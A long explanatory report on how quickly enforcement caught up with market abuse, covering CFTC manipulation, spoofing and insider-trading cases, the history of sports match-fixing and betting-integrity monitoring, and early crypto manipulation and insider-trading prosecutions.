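The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, the main American futures law, protected customers from their brokers. A broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order can trade for himself first and profit when the order moves the price, which is called front-running. It was already illegal in 1989, when prosecutors indicted more than 40 traders at Chicago's two big futures exchanges on charges that included it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Planning to Restrict Dual Trading*.

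A broker who front-runs a customer commits information abuse, because using the customer's confidential information breaches the broker's duty. Charges for one form of information abuse in the futures markets therefore came at least 26 years before the case usually counted as those markets' first for insider trading.

Congress added other narrow bans. When it created the CFTC in 1974, it barred the agency's own officials from trading futures and from leaking what they learned at work. The CFTC's 1984 report recommended restrictions on exchange staff, and in 1992 Congress made it a crime for exchange employees and board members to trade on confidential information from their positions. These people learn about other traders' positions and coming rule changes, and they have no crop or oil to hedge, so banning their trading does little harm to the market.

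### An almost unprovable offence

Congress banned price manipulation in 1936 without defining it. Courts and the CFTC eventually settled on four things that the agency had to prove, which Goelman, in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, lists:

1. The trader was able to influence market prices.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The trader caused it.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

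The second requirement, an artificial price, caused the most trouble. An artificial price does not reflect supply and demand, but a manipulator's own orders are also demand. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, quote the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, who thought that nobody could tell real demand from artificial demand.

The CFTC's case against the trader Don Wilson and his firm DRW shows how the test works. In the first half of 2011, DRW held interest rate contracts whose daily value depended on a settlement price, which the exchange based partly on bids made during a 15-minute window. DRW submitted more than 2,500 bids in that window. None led to a trade, but together they raised the settlement price and made DRW's contracts worth millions of dollars more. Wilson did not deny that he wanted the price to rise, but argued that the old price was too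 low. In 2018 Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for him because the CFTC had not shown that the higher price was artificial.

Goelman, who ran the CFTC's enforcement division during the lawsuit, complains that most traders can give a reason why the price they prefer is the right one. He had a stake in the case, but the criticism is fair. Sullivan also had a good reason for his decision, since DRW was willing to buy at the prices it bid. Spoofers aren't willing to buy at the prices they bid, so a ban on spoofing would probably not have caught DRW either.

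### Did the CFTC really win only one case?

Writers often repeat that the CFTC won a single manipulation case in its first decades. A common source is *De Principatibus*, a 2009 speech by Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner who was campaigning for an easier standard of proof. He said the agency had "successfully prosecuted and won a single case" of futures manipulation in 35 years.

The case concerned Anthony DiPlacido, a broker on the floor of the New York Mercantile Exchange. According to the CFTC (2009), he manipulated the settlement prices of electricity futures on three days between April and July 1998. The agency charged him in August 2001, 40 months after the first. One of its administrative judges ruled against him, and the commissioners upheld the ruling in November 2008. A federal appeals court agreed in October 2009 but cut his penalty from $1 million to $680,000. The agency's one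 victory took more than eleven years from the first trade.

The claim is accurate if it covers only contested manipulation cases that the CFTC itself won and did not later lose. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues repeat it for a 37-year period and note that the agency settled many other cases. Chilton said that the CFTC had filed 35 manipulation or attempted manipulation cases since 2001 and imposed nearly $460 million in penalties. The largest settlement, with the oil company BP in 2007, was $303 million.

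The agency had also at first won a case against George Frey and Edward Cox. An administrative judge found them guilty of manipulation over an alleged price squeeze in 1971, but the commissioners later overturned the finding, as Cudahy (1991) recounted in an appeals court opinion. In a squeeze, a trader controls so much of the supply that anyone who has promised to deliver must pay the price he sets. The claim also leaves out the Department of Agriculture, which policed futures before the CFTC existed. The department won a contested manipulation case against the grain company Cargill, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1971.

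So the old ban had some effect, mostly because companies preferred settling to fighting. But a settlement doesn't show that the regulator could have met the test. After BP paid to settle, prosecutors brought criminal charges against four people involved in its trading, and in 2009 a judge threw out the manipulation charge.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

Three of the act's changes matter here.

Congress banned federal employees, including members of Congress and their staff, from using confidential government information to trade futures for personal gain. It also banned them from leaking the information, and others from knowingly trading on a leak. Officials called this the Eddie Murphy rule, after the film *Trading Places* (1983), in which two commodity brokers try to profit from a stolen government crop report.

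The act also banned spoofing by name, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The CFTC has to prove that the trader intended to cancel when placing the order, but not that the price was artificial, that the trader caused it or that anyone set out to manipulate the market. The ban took effect with the rest of the act's futures provisions on July 16, 2011, according to vLex.

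Some traders objected that the definition of spoofing was too broad. According to Bloomberg Law's *Recent Developments in CFTC Enforcement* (2016), two industry associations told the CFTC in 2011 that traders often have good reasons to cancel an order, even very quickly. A trader who cancels because the price has moved has done nothing wrong, but their order record may look the same as a spoofer's. The CFTC issued guidance in May 2013, two months before its first case.

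The third change was a general power against fraud. Congress copied the key words of the 1934 securities law, "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", into the Commodity Exchange Act and gave the CFTC a year to write a rule. The agency modelled Rule 180.1 on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and published the final text on July 14, 2011, a week before the deadline. The rule took effect on August 15, though Bloomberg Law gives July 14 as the effective date.

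### What Rule 180.1 covers and what it leaves lawful

Rule 180.1 bans fraud and fraud-based manipulation, including attempts, in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on a price or interest rate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission does not have to prove an effect on prices or a deliberate plan. Recklessness is enough, meaning conduct so careless that the trader almost certainly knew what he was doing.

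The CFTC had to decide how much of securities law to adopt along with its wording. Its *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) describes what the 27 commenters asked for. CME Group, which owns the largest American futures exchanges, wanted the agency to keep the misappropriation theory out of futures law. Several fuel sellers wanted a ban on insider trading.

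The CFTC wrote that derivatives markets "have long operated in a way" that lets people trade on important private information they obtained lawfully, and it continued to allow this. But trading on private information can break its rule if the trader breached an existing duty or obtained the information by fraud or deception. The duty may come from a law, an agreement or an understanding.

For the wheat exporter, this means the following:

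| Conduct | Under Rule 180.1 |
|---|---|
| The exporter hedges its own secret sale | Lawful |
| The exporter answers "no comment" when asked about the sale | Lawful |
| The exporter denies the sale in order to buy futures more cheaply | Fraud |
| An analyst guesses at the sale after counting trucks from a public road, and trades | Lawful |
| An employee secretly buys futures for himself because of the sale, against company rules | Can be fraud against the employer |
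| An outsider tricks an employee into revealing the sale, and trades | Can be fraud |

A federal court also limited Rule 180.1 in 2015, holding that it covers manipulation only when deception is involved. The case was against Kraft, a food company that the CFTC accused of manipulating wheat prices. Goelman thinks DRW's openness about its aims would probably have defeated a case under the new rule too.

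Rule 180.1 is now also the main federal anti-fraud rule for event contracts, according to *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026).

### The first cases

Michael Coscia began spoofing 23 days after the ban took effect, going by the dates in the CFTC's order. From August 8 to October 18, 2011, his firm, Panther Energy Trading, ran a computer program in 18 futures contracts, including crude oil, corn and wheat. The program placed a small order to sell, then several large orders to buy at rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and bought from the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in the other direction.

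The CFTC (2013) announced its order against Coscia and Panther on July 22, 2013, and called it the first case under the spoofing ban. They paid a $1.4 million penalty, gave up $1.4 million in profits and accepted a one-year trading ban. CME Group and Britain's FCA also punished Coscia. Prosecutors indicted him in October 2014, and a jury convicted him in November 2015.

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, used a similar program. On April 21, 2015, the authorities announced charges against him and accused him of contributing to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The spoofing ban did not exist at the time of the crash, so they needed older laws to cover that day's trading, and the CFTC charged him with price manipulation as well as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

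Arya Motazedi traded gasoline futures for a large company and knew when, how much and at what prices it planned to trade. According to the CFTC (2015), between September 3 and November 26, 2013, he arranged at least 34 trades in which his employer bought from his personal accounts at high prices or sold to them at low ones. At least 12 times, he also placed orders for those accounts ahead of his employer's. The CFTC's order, issued on December 2, 2015, required him to repay the company's $216,955.80 loss and pay a $100,000 penalty, and permanently banned him from trading. *CFTC clamps down on insider trading in derivatives*, on the news site Risk.net, called this the agency's first successful insider trading case in 41 years.

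The largest spoofing settlement came in September 2020, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million. The CFTC found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and Treasury futures from at least 2008 to 2016.

| Case | Conduct | Public case | Years from conduct | Years from new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panther and Coscia, spoofing | August–October 2011 | July 2013 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
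| Sarao, spoofing and manipulation | Included May 6, 2010 | April 2015 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Motazedi, insider trading | September–November 2013 | December 2015 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| JPMorgan, spoofing | 2008–2016 | September 2020 | About 12 | 9.2 |

The years from conduct run from the earliest date in the CFTC's findings, or from the flash crash for Sarao. The new rule is Rule 180.1 for Motazedi and, for the three spoofing cases, the ban that took effect in July 2011.

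### Was the missing rule the bottleneck?

The lack of a rule against spoofing explains much of the delay in enforcement. The statute passed in 2010 covers conduct "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing, so traders already knew about the practice. It must also have been profitable, because JPMorgan's traders kept it up for eight years. The CFTC had won one contested case in 35 years under the 1936 ban on manipulation, but it brought its first case under the new ban within about two years. By the end of 2015 it had also charged Sarao, two traders in the United Arab Emirates and Igor Oystacher, a Chicago trader.

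The earliest spoofing in these cases dates from 2008, and the first enforcement case came about five years later. The ban took effect roughly three years into that period. The true lag may be much longer, up to about 21 years if spoofing began when CME's electronic trading platform, where Coscia traded, opened in 1992.

The ban made spoofing cases easier to win, but determined enforcers could have brought some under the old law. Attempted manipulation was easier to prove than manipulation, because the CFTC had to show only intent and some act to carry it out. In 2012 it used that charge against Eric Moncada over large wheat futures orders that he had placed and cancelled in October 2009. In 2014 he agreed to pay $1.56 million. Prosecutors could also charge spoofers with wire fraud, to which Sarao pleaded guilty.

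The CFTC's budget also rose, from $146 million in 2009 to $250 million in 2015, according to Bloomberg Law, and the 2010 flash crash had drawn public attention to computerised trading. A bigger agency under more pressure would probably have brought more cases under any rule, and the effects of the new rules, the larger budget and the public pressure cannot be separated using the available record.

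The JPMorgan case is the best evidence that banning spoofing was not enough. In his *Statement at the CFTC Public Meeting on Anti-Manipulation and Disruptive Trading Practices*, Commissioner Chilton (2010) said that the agency had been investigating the silver market for more than two years and that he believed people had repeatedly tried to influence its prices. The CFTC closed the investigation in September 2013 without bringing a case, five years after it began and two years after the ban took effect. The agency's 2020 order found that JPMorgan's traders had been spoofing silver futures during the investigation.

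*Anti-Spoofing Enforcement* (2019) describes a further series of criminal and civil actions from January 2018, although the only criminal spoofing trial that year ended in an acquittal. The bank's spoofing had continued until 2016, after Coscia's conviction, so the early cases did not deter everyone. There were repeated spoofing cases by 2015, but the case record doesn't measure whether spoofing declined, so it can't show that enforcement worked.

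The missing rule explains less of the delay in insider trading cases. Much of that delay was a policy decision, because Congress and the CFTC had mostly chosen not to ban insider trading in futures until 2010. Prosecutors could also have charged employees like Motazedi with wire fraud over futures trades long before Rule 180.1, because the Supreme Court's reasoning in the 1987 Winans case was not limited to shares.

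The rule led to few cases at first. The case against Motazedi came more than four years after the rule took effect, and the next, against a trader named Ruggles, came in 2016, according to The National Law Review. Either few employees were cheating in this way or few were getting caught. Exchanges and employers were better placed than the CFTC to notice cheating, since they held the trading records and knew who worked for whom. The CFTC thanked CME Group's market regulation staff for their help in the Motazedi case, and CME announced its own order against him on the same day.

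## How long has sport taken to police fixed games and bets on inside information?

Sport has often punished a fix within about a year of learning of it, but some fixes stayed hidden much longer. Eight Chicago baseball players were indicted a year after the 1919 World Series, and three Pakistani cricketers were charged within six months of a rigged match in 2010. College basketball players took bribes for about four years before the arrests of 1951. In the United States, legal sports betting spread after May 2018, and the first criminal charges over a player who rigged his own performance came in June 2024.

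Sport has no equivalent of the CFTC, so leagues, prosecutors and bookmakers police fixed games and bets on inside information. Bookmakers hold most of the betting records.

### Thrown games and the point spread

Baseball's National League acted quickly on an early fix, expelling four Louisville players for life in 1877 for throwing games that season. Over the next four decades, however, club owners ignored or hushed up many rumours of fixing.

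In October 1919 the Chicago White Sox lost the World Series to the Cincinnati Reds after gamblers bribed several Chicago players. A grand jury began investigating in September 1920 and indicted eight players that autumn. Illinois had no law against throwing a baseball game, so prosecutors charged the players with conspiracy to defraud. The jury acquitted them on August 2, 1921.

By then the owners had hired a federal judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, as baseball's first commissioner and given him sweeping power over players. He banned all eight for life the day after the acquittal. A league can act on weaker proof than a criminal court needs, and Landis's bans did more than the prosecution to show that fixers would be punished.

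The next wave of fixing came with the point spread, a new kind of bet that caught on with American bookmakers in the 1940s. Under it, a team favoured by ten points must win by more than ten for its backers to collect. This made lopsided games worth betting on. It also let players take a bribe and still win the game, as long as they won by less than the spread, a practice called point shaving.

Prosecutors found that 32 players at seven colleges had helped fix 86 basketball games between 1947 and 1950. The scandal broke in January 1951 because Junius Kellogg, a player at Manhattan College, reported a bribe offer. New York already had a bribery law that covered athletes, so the district attorney, Frank Hogan, could make arrests within weeks. About four years passed between the first known bribes and the first arrests, and for nearly all of that time the authorities did not know about the fixing.

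Point shaving continued after the arrests, and a second large scandal followed in 1961. Congress passed the Sports Bribery Act in 1964, 17 years after Hogan's earliest fix. The act, which prosecutors still use, made it a federal crime to use bribery to influence a sporting contest through a scheme that crosses state lines.

### Exchanges, integrity units and a rigged no-ball

In the 1990s, illegal bookmakers in South Asia took bets on international cricket matches by telephone. In 1994 a bookmaker paid two Australian stars, Shane Warne and Mark Waugh, for information about pitches and weather. Their board fined them in 1995 and kept the fines secret until 1998.

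In April 2000 Delhi police revealed that, while tapping phones in an extortion inquiry, they had overheard South Africa's captain, Hansie Cronje, discussing fixes with a bookmaker. The South African board banned him for life that October. The International Cricket Council, the sport's world governing body, set up an anti-corruption unit the same year, six years after the payments to Warne and Waugh. The officials who knew about those payments had hidden them.

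Also in 2000, the British company Betfair opened an online betting exchange, where customers bet against one another instead of against a bookmaker. A customer could "lay" a horse, meaning bet that it would lose. A jockey or owner who knew a horse was unfit could now profit from its defeat without having to guess which rival would win. The exchange kept a record of every bet and the account behind it, and in 2003 it agreed to share information about suspicious bets with the Jockey Club, which then ran British racing.

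Tennis acted later. In August 2007 Nikolay Davydenko, the world number four, played a much lower-ranked opponent in Poland. Gamblers bet heavily against him even after he won the first set, and he retired injured in the third. Betfair cancelled all the bets. The men's tour investigated for about a year and cleared both players. Meanwhile, the sport's governing bodies ordered a review, and they created the Tennis Integrity Unit in 2008. In 2011, eleven years after Betfair's exchange opened, Daniel Köllerer became the first player to be banned for life for match-fixing.

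In August 2010, two Pakistani bowlers at Lord's cricket ground in London deliberately overstepped the line to bowl no-balls at moments their captain's agent had named in advance. The agent had sold the information to an undercover *News of the World* reporter for £150,000. This was spot-fixing, in which players rig a detail of a match but not its result. A no-ball gives the opposing team one run, so neither bowler had to do anything that would lose the match.

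In February 2011 British prosecutors announced charges against the captain, Salman Butt, the bowlers Mohammad Asif and Mohammad Amir, and their agent over the sale of no-balls. They used a cheating offence in the Gambling Act 2005 along with older corruption law. The cricket authorities banned the three players for at least five years that month, and all four men received prison sentences in November. The case moved fast because a journalist had supplied recordings and the date of the offence, but nobody knows how many no-balls such agents sold before 2010.

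International law took longer. The Council of Europe opened its convention on the manipulation of sports competitions for signature at Macolin, Switzerland, in September 2014. It requires each country that joins to run a national platform through which police, bookmakers and sports bodies share warnings, and to criminalize manipulation that involves coercion, corruption or fraud. The convention needed only five ratifications, but it did not take effect until September 2019.

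### The United States after 2018

The episode with the clearest starting date began on May 14, 2018, when the US Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. Legal betting has since spread to 39 states, according to an Associated Press report carried by News 12, *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). Customers could now bet by phone on hundreds of details of a game during play.

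Wire fraud law and the Sports Bribery Act covered this conduct from the start, but the early cases took years to appear. In April 2023 the University of Alabama's baseball coach, Brad Bohannon, told a bettor that the team's starting pitcher would not play. The bettor tried to bet $100,000 against Alabama at a sportsbook counter in Ohio, where staff refused most of the bet. The university fired Bohannon six days after the game.

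Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors left games on January 26 and March 20, 2024, complaining of injury or illness, after bettors had wagered that his statistics would be low. One of them placed an $80,000 combined bet on the March game that would have paid $1.1 million, but the bookmaker froze the bet. The NBA banned Porter on April 17. Prosecutors charged the first of the bettors on June 4, and Porter pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in July.

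The first criminal case of this kind came six years after the Supreme Court's decision and about 18 months after December 2022, when Damon Jones began selling information to bettors. The six years include a period when many states had not yet opened their markets, and the 18 months are a minimum.

Prosecutors announced the NBA indictment of Jones, Terry Rozier and four others on October 23, 2025. All but Rozier have since pleaded guilty (Halvorsen, 2026, *Fifth guilty plea leaves Rozier alone for betting trial*). The latest was Deniro Laster, who pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy on December 2, 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Deniro Laster Pleads Guilty in Rozier NBA Betting Case*). Rozier's lawyer argues that a text message from a co-defendant shows Rozier did not know about the scheme (Purdum, 2026, *Attorneys clash over text meaning in Rozier betting case*). Rozier's trial is due in February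 2027.

A separate indictment announced that day concerned rigged poker games. Its best-known defendant, the former Portland coach Chauncey Billups, is due to stand trial in March 2027, according to Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians baseball team, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging individual pitches. The trial focused on 20 pitches, 18 of them by Clase, and prosecutors said gamblers made at least $460,000 from the 20. On December 7, 2026, a jury convicted Clase on all four conspiracy counts, including one of conspiring to influence sporting contests by bribery. It convicted Ortiz of conspiracy to launder money and acquitted him on three other counts. It also convicted Robinson Vasquez, a bettor, of wire fraud conspiracy, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians'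 Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026). The judge has not set a date for sentencing.

The college case followed in January 2026, when federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged more than two dozen people over point shaving in American college games and China's professional league. *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reports that at least 20 players from more than a dozen college programs were involved. Jalen Smith, who recruited players, was sentenced in October to 72 months in prison and ordered to repay about $1.1 million. Dyquavion Short, who played for the University of New Orleans, received a much lighter sentence of one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case* (Tupikova, 2026).

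The same bettors appear in several cases. Shane Hennen, a Las Vegas gambler, faced charges in three federal cases over games played between 2022 and 2025, according to Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026). In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to bribery and wire fraud in the college case, and to two conspiracy counts in a New York case. Investigators who catch one bettor can follow his messages to players in other leagues, which probably helps explain why the cases came close together.

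The delays in the three best-documented cases of individual players look like this:

| Player | First known misconduct | First warning | First charge in the case | Time unnoticed | Time from warning to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | January 2024 | March 2024 | June 2024 | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Rozier (alleged) | March 2023 | Same day | October 2025 | None | 31 months |
| Clase | May 2023 | June 2025 | November 2025 | 25 months | 4 months |

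The case lag was 31 months for Rozier and 30 months for Clase, but for opposite reasons. Bookmakers noticed the bets on Rozier at once, and several stopped taking them before the game was over. The NBA, which could question players but not search their friends' phones, investigated and found no violation. In Clase's case, nobody appears to have raised an alarm for two years. Then the betting company FanDuel flagged unusual bets on a pitch that Ortiz threw on June 27, 2025, and the FBI took both pitchers' phones on July 11.

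Legal betting may have increased corruption, since it created more bets to rig and more customers to place them. But some of the increase in cases must come from better detection, because licensed bookmakers, unlike illegal ones, know who their customers are and report odd bets. The record of prosecutions doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

### Why a single pitch is easy to rig

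Most of these cases involved proposition or "prop" bets, which pay out on a detail such as a player's rebounds or the speed of a pitch. Gamblers would probably need several players to fix the result of a baseball game, but Clase could fix a pitch alone by throwing it into the dirt. Porter's part was even simpler, because a player who leaves after three minutes is almost certain to finish with low statistics.

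A player can also fix a pitch without his teammates noticing. Bo Naylor, who caught seven of the pitches that prosecutors said Clase had fixed, testified that he never noticed anything unusual. A prosecutor told the jury that "a pitch can be both strategically sound and fixed", according to Inquisitr. Most such pitches do the team very little harm, although a batter who took one of Ortiz's suspect pitches went on to hit a home run.

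The main drawback for the fixer is that a large stake stands out, because few honest customers bet much on such details. That is how Porter's bettors got caught. The bettors in the Clase case spread their money more thinly, and the $460,000 works out at about $23,000 a pitch.

Leagues and states responded with limits on the bets:

- **NBA, 2024.** After the Porter case, the league's betting partners stopped offering bets that a player on a ten-day or two-way contract would fall short of a statistical mark. These are the lowest-paid players.
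- **States, 2024.** The NCAA, which governs American college sport, asked states to ban bets on individual college athletes. Ohio, Maryland and Louisiana did so that year.
- **Baseball, November 2025.** A day after the Clase indictment became public, Major League Baseball announced that bookmakers with more than 98 percent of the American market would cap bets on single pitches at $200. They also agreed to keep such bets out of parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout.

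Baseball's $200 cap on pitch bets limits the profit from fixing a pitch. At even odds, a gang would need 115 winning bets to make $23,000 on one pitch, and 115 people betting on the same pitch would be hard to organise and easy to spot. The NBA's limit is narrower and based on the idea that poorly paid players are the ones at risk. Clase and Rozier don't fit that description. Clase had a $20 million contract, and Rozier is fighting the NBA over $26 million, according to Law360's *Rozier's Betting Case Set For 2027 Amid $26M NBA Fight*.

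Bookmakers object that bans send customers to illegal sites, where nobody watches for fixes. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which monitors betting for its bookmaker members, points to Ontario, Canada. Legal sites there took 5 percent of online sports betting revenue in 2022, the year the province opened its market, and 85 percent in 2023, according to IBIA's *Integrity Report* (2026). Although those figures show that people will move to legal sites when they can, they aren't evidence that people leave when one kind of bet is banned. IBIA's members also earn money from prop bets. State bans don't settle a separate dispute about sports contracts on prediction markets.

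### From expected odds to an investigation

David Forrest and Ian McHale (2019), in *Using Statistics to Detect Match Fixing in Sport*, describe the method that monitoring companies use in football and tennis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. **Forecast.** A statistical model estimates each player's or team's chance of winning from past results. During play it updates the estimate with the score and the time left.
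2. **Convert the odds.** Monitors turn the odds on betting sites into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker pays $1.50 for each dollar staked on player A and $2.60 on player B. Dividing one by each price gives 0.667 and 0.385. They add up to 1.052 because the bookmaker takes a margin, so A's chance is 0.667 ÷ 1.052, or about 63 percent.
3. **Compare.** If the prices move to $2.40 and $1.57 before the match, A's implied chance drops to about 40 percent. Should the model still put it near 63 percent, the gap triggers a closer look.
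4. **Look for an innocent reason.** An analyst checks for news of an injury, bad weather, or a bookmaker's mistake in setting the first price.
5. **Report.** If no good explanation turns up, the monitor sends an alert to the sport's governing body or the regulator.
6. **Investigate.** Only then does someone with the power to demand phones, bank records and interviews try to prove a fix.

Monitoring odds works best for large markets, such as the winner of a match. The odds on a single pitch may hardly move, so monitors have to rely on customer accounts. They look for new accounts, stakes far above a customer's usual size, or a group of people in one town making the same obscure bet. Only bookmakers can see these records, so outside monitors depend on bookmakers to pass on what they notice.

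Most alerts go no further than the fifth step. In the third quarter of 2025, the regulator in Malta, which licenses many online bookmakers, shared 49 alerts. It decided that 27 needed no report, sent 13 reports to sports bodies and still had nine in progress, according to iGaming Capital's *Football and tennis dominate suspicious betting cases, MGA Q3 2025 report shows*.

### How many alerts there are, and how many are right

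IBIA reported 300 suspicious betting alerts in 2025, up from 232 in 2024 (*Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity*, 2026). It attributes the 29 percent rise to wider monitoring. It reported another 70 alerts in the first quarter of 2026 (*Integrity Report*, first quarter of 2026) and 76 in the second.

Sportradar, a data company that monitors matches for leagues, counts many more. Its *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) lists 1,116 suspicious matches in 12 sports and 94 countries, down from 1,128 the year before. Football (soccer) had 618 of the 2025 matches and basketball 233. The company monitored more than a million events, according to its *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026). Sportradar treats the fall as evidence that integrity measures work, but a 1 percent change is too small to show that.

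Sportradar flagged about one event in 900, while IBIA, which monitors more than 1.5 million events a year, flagged one in 5,000, so the two bodies are clearly measuring different things. Counts also depend on how hard people look for suspicious betting. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, treats the number of reports it receives as a sign of vigilance as well as of risk. Malta's regulator has concluded that a low number of reports can reflect tight controls, such as low betting limits, according to *MGA Review* (2026), though it also found gaps in how bookmakers pass on their suspicions.

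Only three of IBIA's 76 alerts in the second quarter of 2026 concerned events in the United States, and all three were in tennis. The quarter covered the NBA playoffs and nearly half of the baseball season. Either American fixers had stopped or become careful, or the monitors were missing small bets like those that made money for Clase's friends.

A betting alert alone is weak evidence of fixing. The International Tennis Integrity Agency warns in its *Quarterly update Q4 2025* that odd betting can come from badly set odds, well-informed customers, or a player's fitness or form. Because fixing is also rare, even a good test produces many false alarms. Suppose one match in 1,000 is fixed, and a test catches 90 percent of fixed matches but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. In a million matches, it would flag 900 fixed matches and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of its alerts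 would be right.

Sportradar's real rate of false alarms per match must be far lower than in that example. Even if all 1,116 of its suspicious matches were honest, it would have wrongly flagged only about 0.1 percent of the events it monitored. But that doesn't show what share of the 1,116 were fixed, or how many fixes it missed. Outsiders can't work this out from proven cases either. Sanctions announced in 2025 that drew on IBIA's data involved 54 matches, but because investigations can take years, those matches may not be among that year's 300 alerts.

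Forrest and McHale report that the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in most international sports, has treated this kind of evidence as primary evidence of fixing. In such cases, the analysts' explanations matter at least as much as the model, because a panel can test those explanations.

Published tests of a purely statistical method are less reassuring. In *Point Shaving*, Justin Wolfers (2006) compared the results of about 44,000 college basketball games with their point spreads. If a team is favoured by 14 points and the spread is a fair forecast, the team should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Point shaving would move some results from the second group into the first, because bribed players on the favoured team still want to win.

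Wolfers found no such imbalance among teams with modest spreads, but too many favourites of more than 12 points won without covering the spread. He estimated that about 6 percent of these strong favourites had been willing to shave points, which came to roughly 1 percent of all games, or nearly 500 over 16 seasons.

Dan Bernhardt and Steven Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, replied that honest play could produce the same pattern. A team that leads by 20 points rests its best players and runs down the clock, because it gains nothing from winning by 30. They found much the same imbalance in games on which bookmakers had posted no spread, where players had little reason to shave points. Some games in Wolfers's sample may still have been fixed, but this finding removes the best reason for treating the imbalance as a measure of corruption, so the 6 percent estimate should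 not be used as one.

The college case of 2026 shows another weakness in the test. Some of the bribed players faced teams coached by Rick Pitino and Dusty May, both national champions, so their own teams were probably underdogs. An underdog that shaves points loses by more than the spread, which makes the favourite cover too often. Wolfers's test looks for favourites that cover too seldom, so shaving by underdogs would have hidden some of the shaving by favourites.

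## How fast did enforcement reach crypto markets, and did it hold?

Between 2022 and 2024, American prosecutors charged several crypto traders within about a year of their trades, and one of them within eleven weeks. They relied on old laws, mainly the wire fraud statute, so they did not have to wait for Congress. Judges later threw out or overturned the charges in three of the four best-known cases. Only the convictions in the Coinbase case still stand, and they rest on guilty pleas. The European Union wrote market abuse rules for crypto before it had any famous cases, and that took more than four years.

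### What researchers found

Justin Wolfers had only scores and point spreads when he looked for rigged basketball games. Crypto researchers can often see the trades themselves, because public blockchains record them and exchanges' private records sometimes leak.

The best-documented early abuse took place at Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that handled most of the world's bitcoin trading in 2013. *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Gandal, Hamrick, Moore and colleagues, 2018) used leaked trading records to find that two automated traders had acquired about 600,000 bitcoins, worth $188 million, apparently without paying for them. The price rose by an average of about 4 percent on days when they traded and fell slightly on other days. The paper concluded that their buying probably caused bitcoin's climb from about $150 to more than $1,000 in late 2013. The evidence is strong but indirect,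 since the traders may have been busiest when others were also keen to buy.

Japanese police arrested Mark Karpelès, who ran Mt. Gox, in August 2015, about two and a half years after the suspicious buying began. In 2019 a Tokyo court convicted him of falsifying the exchange's electronic records and acquitted him of embezzlement. The conviction did not concern the price of bitcoin, and Japan did not ban the manipulation of crypto prices until May 2020.

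Fake volume was more widespread. It comes from wash trading, in which an exchange, or a firm working for a token's creators, trades with itself to make the market look busy. Busy exchanges rank higher on comparison sites, and busy tokens attract buyers. In March 2019 the fund manager Bitwise told the SEC that about 95 percent of reported bitcoin trading was fake. Bitwise wanted approval for a bitcoin fund, so it had a reason to argue that the real market was small and orderly.

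*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested the records of 29 exchanges for patterns that real trading usually produces. In most natural sets of numbers, for example, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and only about 5 percent with a 9. People also tend to trade in round amounts, while programs that invent trades often do not. Regulated exchanges passed these tests. The researchers estimated that fake trades averaged more than 70 percent of reported volume on the unregulated ones.

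*Insider Trading in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Félez-Viñas, Johnson and Putniņš, 2022) compared token prices in the days before Coinbase's listing announcements, from September 2018 to May 2022, with stock prices in insider trading cases that prosecutors had brought. Token prices rose before the announcements much as share prices had in those cases. The paper estimated that insiders had traded ahead of 10 to 25 percent of the listings.

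That estimate probably includes some honest buyers. Coinbase has said that outsiders could sometimes spot it testing a new token on the blockchain, and anyone who noticed could lawfully buy. Some of the early price rises must also have come from Ishan Wahi's associates, whose trades fall within the study's period. The study appeared in August 2022, a few weeks after prosecutors charged him.

People already suspected insider trading ahead of crypto listings in December 2017, when the price of Bitcoin Cash jumped in the hours before Coinbase began offering it. Coinbase opened an internal inquiry.

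### Old laws for new trades

Nathaniel Chastain was the first person charged with insider trading in digital assets. He chose which non-fungible tokens the marketplace OpenSea would feature on its website, and featured tokens usually rose in price. According to the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Chastain* (Menashi, 2025), he bought about fifteen of them before they were featured, mostly through anonymous accounts, and made about $57,000.

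OpenSea's customers caught Chastain. On August 2, 2021, one of them pointed out on Twitter that he had bought a token before it was featured. He replied that he had just wanted to get one before they ran out, and nobody at OpenSea told him to stop. On September 14, another customer traced his "secret wallets" and tagged the company, which asked him to resign the next day. Prosecutors announced the charges on June 1, 2022. Damian Williams, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said, "NFTs might be new, but this type of criminal scheme is not" (Seward, 2022, *DOJ charges first-ever digital asset insider trading case against ex-NFT marketplace exec*).

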